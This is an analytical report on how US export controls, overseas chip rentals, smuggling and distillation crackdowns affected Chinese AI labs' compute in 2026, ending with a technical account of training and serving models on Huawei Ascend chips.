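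In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in south-east Asia. The prosecutors said the company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion had gone to China. No court had convicted the defendants by mid-November. If the charge is true, this one network handled well over a hundred times the value of all the shipments Kondi found.

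Enforcement had not ended the trade. In October a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s even though it was on a US blacklist, according to procurement records that AsiaOne described. By the end of that month a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $100,000 per chip) on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Traders were also offering servers with newer Blackwell chips for over 20 million yuan. Prices rose because either enforcement was making smuggled chips scarcer or demand was growing faster than smugglers could meet it. After the Huang scandal broke, traders began to stockpile chips because they expected a wider crackdown.

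### Renting abroad

A Chinese lab can train a model on advanced American chips without bringing them into China by renting them in another country. For example, a lab in Shenzhen could reserve 4,000 of the 10,000 Nvidia chips in a Malaysian company's data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore, for a year. Its engineers would send their training data to Johor over a network, log in from Shenzhen to start the training run, and download the weights when it finished. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about eight minutes. A lease in Indonesia works the same way. Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so companies still need chips in China for some work.

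Using the chips over a network was lawful before the November rule because BIS did not treat such access as an export. The investor Stephen Wu said, "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." According to TechSpot, the AI Diffusion Rule, which was not enforced, would have closed this gap.

The arrangement depended on the data centre's owner not being Chinese, so investigators looked into who owns Megaspeed. The company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into south-east Asia between 2022 and 2025, and Kondi found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. If its parent company was Chinese, the licence requirement of November 2023 applied to its later purchases. If not, it could openly rent the chips to Chinese customers. Singapore filings also show that an Alibaba subsidiary financed a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, but this financing does not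 establish ownership.

The largest Chinese companies rented Nvidia processors in very large numbers. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 in south-east Asia from Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance and Alibaba sought similar deals. If all 100,000 were B300s, the newest type in these data centres, their combined processing performance would be about 500 times what the November rule allows without a licence. They would do 16-bit arithmetic roughly as fast as 250,000 H100s.

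Smaller labs also used chips abroad. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Officials sometimes mentioned such cases alongside smuggling, but renting from a Thai company that had bought its chips legally would not have broken any US export rule at the time.

The US government had been considering restrictions for months. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access, but the Senate has not acted on it. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that after the release of Kimi K3, BIS began to map how Chinese companies rented chips abroad.

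By 9 November, Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to keep 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If the quota applies to chips, a partner with 10,000 of them could rent at most 4,900 to Chinese customers. Some overseas capacity was therefore already closing to Chinese labs a week before the government's rule appeared.

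### How much of China's computing power was abroad

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would have remote access to overseas computing power equal to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Kok and colleagues report both estimates.

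If 1 million H100-equivalents are 30 per cent of Chinese companies' computing power, the total is about 3.3 million, of which 2.3 million are in China. This is a rough estimate because the two organisations worked separately and may have counted different things. For example, one may include universities and state computing centres while the other counts only companies, and they may convert older or Chinese chips into H100-equivalents differently. A small error in the percentage would also change the total. A share of 25 per cent would give 4 million, and a share of 35 per cent would give 2.9 million.

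The Institute for Progress has its own, higher estimate of the total, 4.6 million, which includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two lower ones. One of its analysts added up the supply of chips and the other estimated how much computing China's AI workloads require, a method that its author admits involves more guesswork. The share of computing power that is abroad depends heavily on which total is right:

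| Source of the total | Total (million H100-equivalents) | Share abroad, if 1 million are abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, from chip supply | 2.7 | 37% |
| ChinaTalk, from workloads | 2.8 | 36% |
| Hutong's share combined with the Institute for Progress figure | 3.3 | 30% |
| Institute for Progress | 4.6 | 22% |

The figure of 1 million is uncertain too. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, with the lower end more likely if press reports of the leases are accurate. The upper limit is so high mostly because cloud companies disclose little about their customers. The evidence seems to support a share of between a fifth and two-fifths, with Hutong's estimate near the middle.

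Rental mattered even more for growth. The Institute for Progress expected China's total to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Overseas capacity would have supplied 1.8 million of the 4.2 million increase, or 43 per cent. If the November rule stopped all growth abroad and nothing replaced it, the total would reach 7 million, growing by about half instead of nearly doubling. The institute used its projections to argue for tighter limits on cloud access and smuggling, so it had some interest in showing a large gap. Its forecast also assumed that Chinese companies could find the chips, money and electricity for nearly three times as much capacity in a single year.

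### What remained open in early December

Suppliers and banks have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four south-east Asian countries, according to a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, cited by SemiAnalysis. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. To revive such a project, the lenders and server makers would have to return even if BIS granted a licence.

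Chinese companies can still rent computing power below the threshold, and existing large rentals may continue until February. SemiAnalysis points out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, though it would be a risky place to train an important model.

The H200 could return to China only if Nvidia resumed shipments and Beijing allowed them in. The chips in Hong Kong are a partial exception, because they no longer belong to Nvidia if customers have paid for them. Beijing could relieve some of the shortage by letting them in. Orders for RTX Pro cards also depend partly on Beijing, whose regulators have been questioning whether companies need them.

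Smuggling was already illegal under US law before the November rule, but the rule may reduce the supply of smuggled chips. Malaysia was a route for smuggled servers as well as a centre for rentals, so if fewer Nvidia chips arrive there, smugglers will have fewer to divert. That shortage would also raise the price of smuggled chips in China.

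## What the shortage has done to the Chinese labs

By early December, journalists had reported one cancelled contract, one missed release date and several forecasts of longer delays. Most of the details came from unnamed sources. The executives who spoke publicly agreed that computing power was short, but said little about how much work they had lost because of it.

### Z.ai

Two unnamed people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead, a smaller model that it built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters.

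One of the two people blamed the delay partly on American labs' defences against distillation. The same person said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but that the November rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, The Business Times reported.

The rule probably had little to do with the missed November date. It took effect on 19 November, and existing rentals can continue until February. Nvidia was already making its cloud partners limit their Chinese business by 9 November, but a model due that month should have been nearly finished by then. The rule's effect on GLM-5.5 is therefore still one person's forecast.

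Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. When it announced GLM-5.4, the company said a new design allowed the model to match others with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the delay to GLM-5.5 matters less than it seems. Z.ai has also switched on part of its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, so it depends less than Moonshot on renting from foreign companies.

### Moonshot AI

Parekh, citing The Information, writes that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and that those chips were vital to training Kimi K3.

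Some technical evidence also suggests that the lab used recent Nvidia chips. A model's weights start as random numbers, and training does not erase every trace of them. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, released by Unemployment Labs on 12 November, Will DePue recovered these traces from published models and searched for the hardware that would have produced them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while the same companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper generation. DePue confirmed the match for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on physical Blackwell chips. The method identifies the chips that generated the starting values, so it is only indirect evidence about the training that followed, and it cannot show which country the chips were in.

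In the week of the November rule, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the end of October, renting one B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, cost $7.72 an hour, according to an index cited by The Business Times. At that price, $150 million would pay for about 2,200 B300s for a year, eleven times as many as a data centre may now provide without a licence. Long contracts are usually cheaper per hour, so Moonshot may have expected more chips.

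Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), which also notes that all the figures for delays at Moonshot and Z.ai come from insiders.

Moonshot may avoid a complete loss, because it can still rent below the threshold and BIS can grant licences. Its main response so far has been to look for more capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too, as it does worldwide. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and it seems to assume in its forecast that it will find substitutes. If computing power alone determined the time between releases, a lab that lost nine-tenths of it would need five years to do six months' work. Moonshot expects the time between releases only to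 double, which implies that it could keep or replace about half of its capacity, or that it would train smaller models.

### DeepSeek

In internal discussions in October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, from about three to six months at the time, if Chinese labs could no longer use distillation at all. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) and Parekh both report this condition, but Parekh omits it in another passage, which makes the nine months look like a result of the chip restrictions as well.

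The researchers made the estimate before Huang resigned and before BIS issued the rule, so it cannot include the rule's effects. If the estimate is right, losing chips could widen the gap beyond nine months, but the reports give no figure from DeepSeek for that.

### MiniMax

MiniMax has been more open about its shortage. On 3 December it released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters that uses 66 billion of them for each token. Three days later, at an event in Shanghai, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, scored the model 50 out of 100. Yan explained that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint, Chi and Xu (2026) reported in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*.

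*MiniMax创始人复盘过去一年* (Liu, 2026) gives a slightly different account of the same event, in which Yan called M4 a small starting point and said most of the gains from reinforcement learning were still to come. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning follows pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from text.

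The November rule did not cause M4's shortage. MiniMax had largely finished pre-training by early October and spent the next two months on reinforcement learning, using a cluster on the scale of ten thousand chips to run 30 or 40 training jobs and experiments at once. The rule was in force for only the last two weeks of that period. MiniMax (2026) refers to "persistent compute constraints" and to the limited supply of HBM in China.

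MiniMax responded by redesigning the model. As a model processes a long text, it stores intermediate results to avoid recalculating them, and these normally fill the HBM. M4 needs a quarter as much space for them per token as its predecessor, and MiniMax moves most of them to solid-state drives, which are slower but much easier to obtain. These savings let existing chips do more, but the company's plans for its next model will use up some of the benefit. MiniMax used the equivalent of 20 per cent of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning and wants to raise that to half of the total. If pre-training stays the same size, reinforcement learning will need five times as much compute as before, and the two stages together about two-thirds more.

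### Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the US embargo would slow AI down but that the domestic supply chain would catch up (Caixin, *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年*, 2026). James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said on the 18 November earnings call that capital spending would stay near its peak through 2027. Tencent would need to make fewer prepayments because it had secured long-term contracts (Yicai Global, *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026).

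Tencent's third-quarter results suggest that it had not run out of chips. The company attributed faster growth in cloud revenue partly to giving more of its computing power to customers who rent processors or pay to use AI models. It made a profit of 63.6 billion yuan (about $9.5 billion) in the quarter. However, these results only run to September, and Tencent's large lease from Oracle now depends on a US licence.

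Alibaba's warning of 19 November was also limited, since it concerned only some of its plans for data centres abroad. Alibaba has its own AI chips, an alternative that few other Chinese developers have.

ByteDance's reported setbacks are Nscale's need for a licence and the paused $480 million loan for the Malaysian site. Both come from ByteDance's suppliers and their lenders. If each chip cost $50,000 including its share of the server, the loan would pay for 9,600 chips. That is far above the rule's threshold, but less than a tenth of the 100,000 that Tencent agreed to lease from Oracle. The pause delays future capacity but doesn't reduce the capacity ByteDance already uses.

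### Why start-ups are more exposed

The large platforms probably lose more chips than the start-ups because they rented more, but a start-up that rents nearly everything abroad loses a larger share of its computing power. Hutong Research estimates that the average share of computing power located abroad is 30 per cent. A company that lost that share would need about eight and a half months to do six months' work, and one that lost half would need a year.

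Platforms like Tencent can also move some of their advertising, video recommendation and chatbot work to weaker chips and keep their best Nvidia processors for training. A start-up has fewer other jobs to move, and it loses revenue if it cuts the capacity that serves its users.

Washington's H200 licences also favoured the platforms, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the approved buyers. A start-up without such chips can rent computing capacity from these companies inside China, but they compete with it in AI models and may keep the capacity for themselves when it is scarce.

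MiniMax's M4 shows how much a start-up's training time depends on the chips it can rent. The model uses 66 billion weights for each token, and only those count towards its training compute. If MiniMax trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 6 × 66 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. The 2,200 B300s that Moonshot might have rented in Indonesia could do this in about two months. It would take about 15 months on 758 H100s, the most that a data centre may provide without a licence.

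Smaller companies can own data centres too. MiniMax used to rely heavily on public cloud services, but it rebuilt 80 per cent of its infrastructure in the past year, and Yan thinks it may now be one of China's largest operators of computing power. A start-up can therefore reduce its exposure, but this takes time and money, and it still needs someone to sell it chips.

### The crackdown on distillation

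OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation much more aggressively in September. According to The News International, Anthropic disclosed that month that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude, which it linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, the intermediate steps by which a model reaches an answer. These steps are useful for training because they show how to solve a problem as well as the solution.

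According to Parekh, Chinese researchers told The Information that the newest American models contain several defences against copying. One is a statistical pattern of word choices too faint for a reader to notice. A rival's model trained on enough of this text may reproduce the pattern, which would be evidence of copying. The American labs also give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. This may do more damage than blocking them, because the rival may not realise that its training data is poor.

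The defences did not work immediately. DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train models they released in October, according to people with direct knowledge cited in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). The labs may have collected many of those answers before the defences improved. By late November the defences had slowed Moonshot's work, and it had started to distil models from Google and Meta instead, according to a person familiar with Moonshot cited by Constantin. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately comment.

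The main reported setbacks therefore have different causes, and some of them have not happened yet:

| Setback | Status in early December | Reported or likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Happened | Partly defences against distillation |
| Moonshot's work slows down | Happened | Defences against distillation |
| Moonshot gives up the Indonesian deal | Happened | The November rule |
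| Banks pause the loan for ByteDance's site | Happened | Caution after the rule |
| M4 disappoints its founder | Happened | A shortage older than the rule |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | Forecast | The November rule |
| Kimi K4 slips to mid-2027 | Forecast | Complete loss of overseas computing power |
| The gap to US models reaches nine months | Forecast | Complete loss of distillation |

So far, the November rule has mainly reduced these companies' planned capacity. Other causes at least partly explain the model delays that had occurred by early December.

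The causes will be harder to separate in future, because a lab that cannot distil needs more computing power. Suppose a lab's model solves a certain kind of difficult problem once in a hundred attempts. To get one correct solution to learn from, the lab must run the model about a hundred times on its own chips, just as it is losing chips. If it had access to a stronger American model that succeeds half the time, it would need only about two attempts, and those would run on American chips. The lab could also pay people to write solutions, but that is slower and expensive.

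### How close Chinese models were before November

The DeepSeek researchers' figure of three to six months is also an estimate of how far behind Chinese models were in October. It came from an internal discussion, so the researchers had little reason to exaggerate how good their own models were.

Other evidence from 2026 points to a small gap. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described China's advances in July as putting more pressure on American companies. The same month, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on open Chinese models. The developers probably wouldn't do this if the models were much worse, though low prices and the freedom to modify the models also help. Chinese models have also led in usage this year on OpenRouter, a service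 that gives developers access to many companies' models, but usage depends on price as well as quality.

Tencent's Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on the Agent Arena test on 6 November, and MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. Neither claim compares the models with the best closed American ones. Yan has acknowledged that Chinese models have been improving more slowly than foreign ones. He said a major reason was their small base models, followed by weaker reinforcement learning. More computing power would help with both, but Yan said MiniMax had also lacked a good enough design and enough high-quality data when it began work on M4 a year earlier.

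Chinese labs may have stayed close to American ones partly by relying on American models. If DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra in October, their results overstate what they could have achieved alone. The evidence that earlier models relied on American ones is weaker. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported in July that researchers saw no evidence for US officials' accusation that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 through distillation, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The researchers and the October report could both be correct, because the report was about later models.

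A gap in months also depends on when someone measures it. Suppose each new Kimi flagship is three months behind the best American model on the day it comes out, and American models improve steadily. If Moonshot released one every six months, it would be nine months behind just before its next release and six months behind on average. If it released one every twelve months, it would be 15 months behind at worst and nine on average. China's best model would lag by less, because other labs release models in between, as MiniMax did with M4 two weeks after the rule took effect.

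## What moving to Ascend involves

A Chinese lab can use Ascend to run a finished model, fine-tune an existing one, pre-train a small model or pre-train its flagship. News reports tend to call all four "adopting" Ascend, although some are much harder than others. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) points out in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that many Chinese teams have adapted a model to run on domestic chips, but very few have trained a main model of more than 100 billion parameters entirely on them.

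### Four uses of Ascend

Running a finished model is the easiest work to move to Ascend, because one server or a small group of servers can hold a complete copy. If a server fails, the operator sends its users to another copy. A small arithmetic error spoils one answer at worst.

Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model. It is part of post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, often by reinforcement learning. The chips must work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight, which requires additional software, and they must exchange the results at every step. Fine-tuning also takes much more memory than running the model. A common training recipe takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips store the weight, its adjustment and a running history of past adjustments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6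 trillion weights, would need about 26 terabytes, compared with 1.6 terabytes to run it at one byte per weight.

Pre-training a smaller model starts from random weights and usually takes trillions of tokens, far more than fine-tuning. Errors too small to affect a single answer can build up over hundreds of thousands of steps, and the lab has no working model to return to if the run goes wrong. Pre-training is not always harder, though, because fine-tuning a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can strain the links between chips more than pre-training one with 29 billion.

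When a lab pre-trains a flagship model on thousands of chips, delays and breakdowns that hardly matter on a few hundred become a large part of the cost, and a failed run can leave the lab without a model to release.

### Replacing CUDA code

Researchers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls kernels, short programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels for Nvidia chips run through Nvidia's CUDA software, and kernels for Ascend run through Huawei's CANN. A CUDA kernel does not work on Ascend, so a lab that switches must find an equivalent in Huawei's library or write one.

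Huawei's library covers the standard operations, but leading labs keep inventing new ones. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's design would have required hundreds of small operations, so the engineers combined most of them into larger "fused" kernels. Fusion saves time because intermediate results stay on the chip instead of going to memory and back. To run the model as efficiently on Ascend, engineers have to rewrite those fused kernels.

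The new kernels also need a different structure. Each core of an Ascend 910 contains one "cube" core, which multiplies matrices, and two "vector" cores, which do most of the other arithmetic, as *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture* (2026) explains. Programmers using Huawei's Ascend C language control where data sits on the chip and when each unit works. Nvidia's hardware handles more of this automatically. If the cube core waits for the vector cores, most of the chip's computing power goes unused, so a literal translation of a CUDA kernel may give correct results but run very slowly.

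Even inference can be difficult on Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes two projects that moved to Ascend: a service in which one model judges the answers of others, and a test system for medical image models. The paper calls the move "far from a recompile". It traces many of the failures to the chip, its compiler, its library of operations and Huawei's inference software, and reports finding little about them in Huawei's documentation. Neither project involved training, though two projects are a small sample.

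DeepSeek has reduced the work with TileLang, a programming language in which engineers describe an operation on blocks of data and a compiler produces the detailed code. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and five of its own software libraries on 30 September. The libraries cover matrix multiplication, attention (the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and communication between chips. DeepSeek publishes separate Ascend versions of the multiplication and communication libraries, so it still needs some chip-specific code even with TileLang.

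Guo Ping, chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, has argued that AI changes so quickly that advantages like CUDA may weaken (translated by Zhou, 2026, in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*). He is partly right, because a new model design makes many old kernels obsolete on Nvidia chips too. But new kernels still tend to appear for CUDA first. DeepSeek tested V4's method of overlapping computation and communication on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but at first released only the CUDA version.

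### Choosing a framework

A lab can keep PyTorch and most of its code by installing Huawei's adapter, which passes PyTorch's operations to CANN. But if an operation has no Ascend version, the program may stop, or it may run that operation on the server's CPU, which is much slower.

The alternative is MindSpore, a framework that Huawei develops alongside the chips and that includes tools for dividing a model across large Ascend systems. A lab that switches to it has to rewrite its training code and teach its engineers the new framework, and the resulting code is harder to move to another maker's chips.

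Moving inference to Ascend is easier. Many companies serve models through vLLM or SGLang, open-source programs that group users' requests and manage memory. Chi and Xu reported that Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, and that Hu Ting, a Huawei engineer, compared the mechanism to a universal socket. A company that already uses vLLM can therefore keep much of its system when it adds Ascend servers.

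China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company that also develops AI models, chose MindSpore. It has worked with Huawei on four generations of models over three years, and the two are now developing MindSpore 3.0 together. A start-up with several years of PyTorch code and no Huawei engineers on site would find switching to MindSpore harder.

### Matching number formats

Developers save memory and time by using shorter numbers, but each chip directly supports only certain number formats. The Ascend 910B multiplies 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, according to *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026). DeepSeek-V4 stores much of its attention data as 8-bit floating-point numbers and does some calculations in a 4-bit format. Engineers must convert these values to run the model on a 910B. Integers are evenly spaced, whereas floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, so a careless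 conversion can round small values to zero or cap large ones. Huawei's newer 950 series supports 8-bit floating point, which reduces the amount of conversion needed.

Z.ai had to do this kind of conversion for GLM-5, a model with 750 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes. To fit the model on a single Ascend server, Z.ai stored most of the weights in 4 bits and the rest in 8 (*GLM-5*, 2026). This takes somewhat more than the 375 gigabytes the weights would fill at 4 bits throughout.

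Very short formats don't always save time. The vector cores must expand 4-bit weights before the cube core can multiply them by 16-bit data, and this extra step can use up the time saved by reading less memory. Very short formats can also reduce accuracy. In *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), 4-bit weights were usually acceptable for models with at least 7 billion parameters, but 3-bit weights often caused a severe loss of accuracy. Some of the better conversion methods were impractical because they rely on a mathematical transform that had no fast Ascend kernel.

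In training, the order of the arithmetic matters too. Starting from 100 million, a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 1 if it subtracts 100 million and then adds 1, but 0 if it adds 1 first, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce slightly different weights, and engineers must work out whether a difference comes from harmless rounding or a faulty kernel. China Telecom and Huawei developed checks to tell the two apart, first on single operations and then on complete training runs, according to *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025).

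### Tuning communication between chips

Most large Chinese models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips continually send tokens to one another.

DeepSeek calculated how fast the links between chips need to be. If a list of h numbers represents each token and each expert has an internal width of d, processing one token in one expert takes 6hd operations and requires the chips to exchange 3h bytes. That is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where d is 3,072. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second therefore needs a link of about 163 gigabytes a second to exchange data while it calculates and, in principle, lose no time. This favours chipmakers whose links are slower than Nvidia's, but only if the software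 overlaps communication and calculation almost perfectly.

Training adds more traffic between chips. Huawei groups its chips into large units called SuperPoDs, with very fast links inside each unit and slower ones between units. Engineers have to divide the model so that the heaviest traffic stays inside a single unit.

One common method, pipeline parallelism, splits the model's layers among groups of chips, and each batch of data passes through the groups in order. A group is idle until the first batch reaches it and after it finishes the last one. With four groups and eight batches, each group is idle about 27 per cent of the time.

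*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom's engineers avoided this loss. Each SuperPoD holds complete copies of the model, with the weights spread over its chips. The chips collect each layer's weights from their neighbours just before they need them, and discard these weights after use. This frequent exchange uses only the fast links within each SuperPoD. The slower links between SuperPoDs carry the combined adjustments to the weights while the chips are still calculating.

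### Handling failures

In a large training run, the chips finish each step together, so one broken chip can stop all the others. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 would have a failure about every five hours. Engineers regularly save the model's state so that after a failure they lose only the work since the last save and the time it takes to find the fault and restart.

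According to Zhidongxi, China Telecom's cluster was available only 81.8 per cent of the time when the company first switched it on, a loss of more than four hours a day. The engineers designed inspections for six types of hidden fault in the computing, network and storage equipment, and found more than 150 problems before the cluster went into service. Availability eventually reached 99.1 per cent, a loss of about 13 minutes a day. The figures come from a broadcast by China Telecom and Huawei, which both have a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the initial figure shows how much computing power a lab can lose after the chips have arrived and the software works.

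### The China Telecom and Meituan training runs

China Telecom used all of these methods to train Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters that uses 17 billion of them for each token. It pre-trained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore. The chips were in Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). The model formally launched on 4 December, according to 谭's *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

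The engineers shaped the model to suit the 910C, which is weaker in vector calculations and memory speed than in matrix multiplication. They chose 45 layers with experts 2,048 units wide over 60 layers with experts 1,536 units wide. Both designs have the same total expert capacity, but the first does larger multiplications with fewer small operations between them, and it trained about 10 per cent faster. China Telecom also reports that its choice of attention mechanism raised the speed of reading long prompts 4.68 times. That figure comes from a simulation that the engineers warn may be optimistic, and Zhidongxi repeats it without the warning.

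They measured several improvements to the training system separately:

| Change | Chips in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing pipeline parallelism | 1,024 | Each step takes 31.8 seconds instead of 36.4 |
| Having one chip do a calculation that several had repeated | 1,024 | Each step takes 28.9 seconds instead of 31.8 |
| Storing costly intermediate results instead of recalculating them | 1,024 | Steps 6.9% shorter |
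| Doing part of the attention calculation earlier | 1,024 | Steps 15.2% shorter |
| Reserving ordinary processors for training work | 512 | Throughput up 1–2% |
| Reserving ordinary processors for training work | 8,192 | Throughput up 5–10% |

Removing pipeline parallelism saved 4.6 seconds per step, which would amount to 16 days over 300,000 steps. Reserving ordinary processors helped more on the large cluster because a delay in one server can hold up every chip waiting for its data.

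Chi and Xu report that tuning raised total training throughput by 15 to 30 per cent. Their separate results are consistent with that range. Removing pipeline parallelism increased throughput by 14 per cent, and reserving processors on the full cluster added 5 to 10 per cent, for a combined gain of 20 to 26 per cent if the first gain also holds on 8,192 chips. The engineers' summary gives the gain from removing pipeline parallelism as 16.1 per cent, which matches step times rounded down to 36 and 31 seconds. All these percentages compare the cluster with its own earlier performance, so they do not measure how it would compare with a cluster of Nvidia chips.

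In November Xing4.1-Preview came third for coding on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, and tied for third on agent tasks. Its agent score was 0.4 points behind the leaders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, which are smaller than their makers' flagship models. Xing4.1-Preview is China Telecom's main model, but it has less than a tenth of the 3 trillion parameters of Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5. It would also need about a quarter of the computing power of MiniMax's M4, which uses 66 billion parameters per token, if both were trained on the same amount of text. The training run therefore shows that Ascend can pre-train a competitive medium-sized model. China Telecom is now training models with around a trillion parameters on Ascend, which would be a closer test of what the leading labs need.

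In June, the Chinese delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, about six times as many as China Telecom used. Chi and Xu name Huawei as the maker of China Telecom's chips but do not name the maker of Meituan's. Huawei is a plausible supplier because few Chinese companies could deliver 50,000 accelerators, but that is not enough to count LongCat-2.0 as an Ascend model. The same applies to ByteDance's Seed-OSS models, which the company says it pre-trained on domestic chips. Both cases support the claim that Chinese labs can train on Chinese chips, but Huawei may not have made those chips.

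### DeepSeek

The best-known failure on Ascend involved DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the problems contributed to the model's delay. The FT's sources blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and weak software. China Telecom later had to do most of its work in the same areas.

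On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all of the model's weights. This was progress, but the team consisted of Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*), and DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model. The announcement gave no training speed or test results, so it is hard to judge whether a lab would choose to work this way.

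DeepSeek's own training still seems to depend on Nvidia. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes a training system built around GPUs, the usual name for Nvidia's type of chip, whereas Huawei calls its processors NPUs. Will DePue also matched the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Nvidia's Blackwell chips by analyzing starting weights. This evidence doesn't rule out some training on Ascend.

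DeepSeek has moved much further on inference. On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes this as DeepSeek's production code, and the company says it already handles a large volume of user traffic. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reported that on Ascend 950DT systems, the model began to answer after a median of 277 milliseconds and then produced 137.9 tokens a second for a single user.

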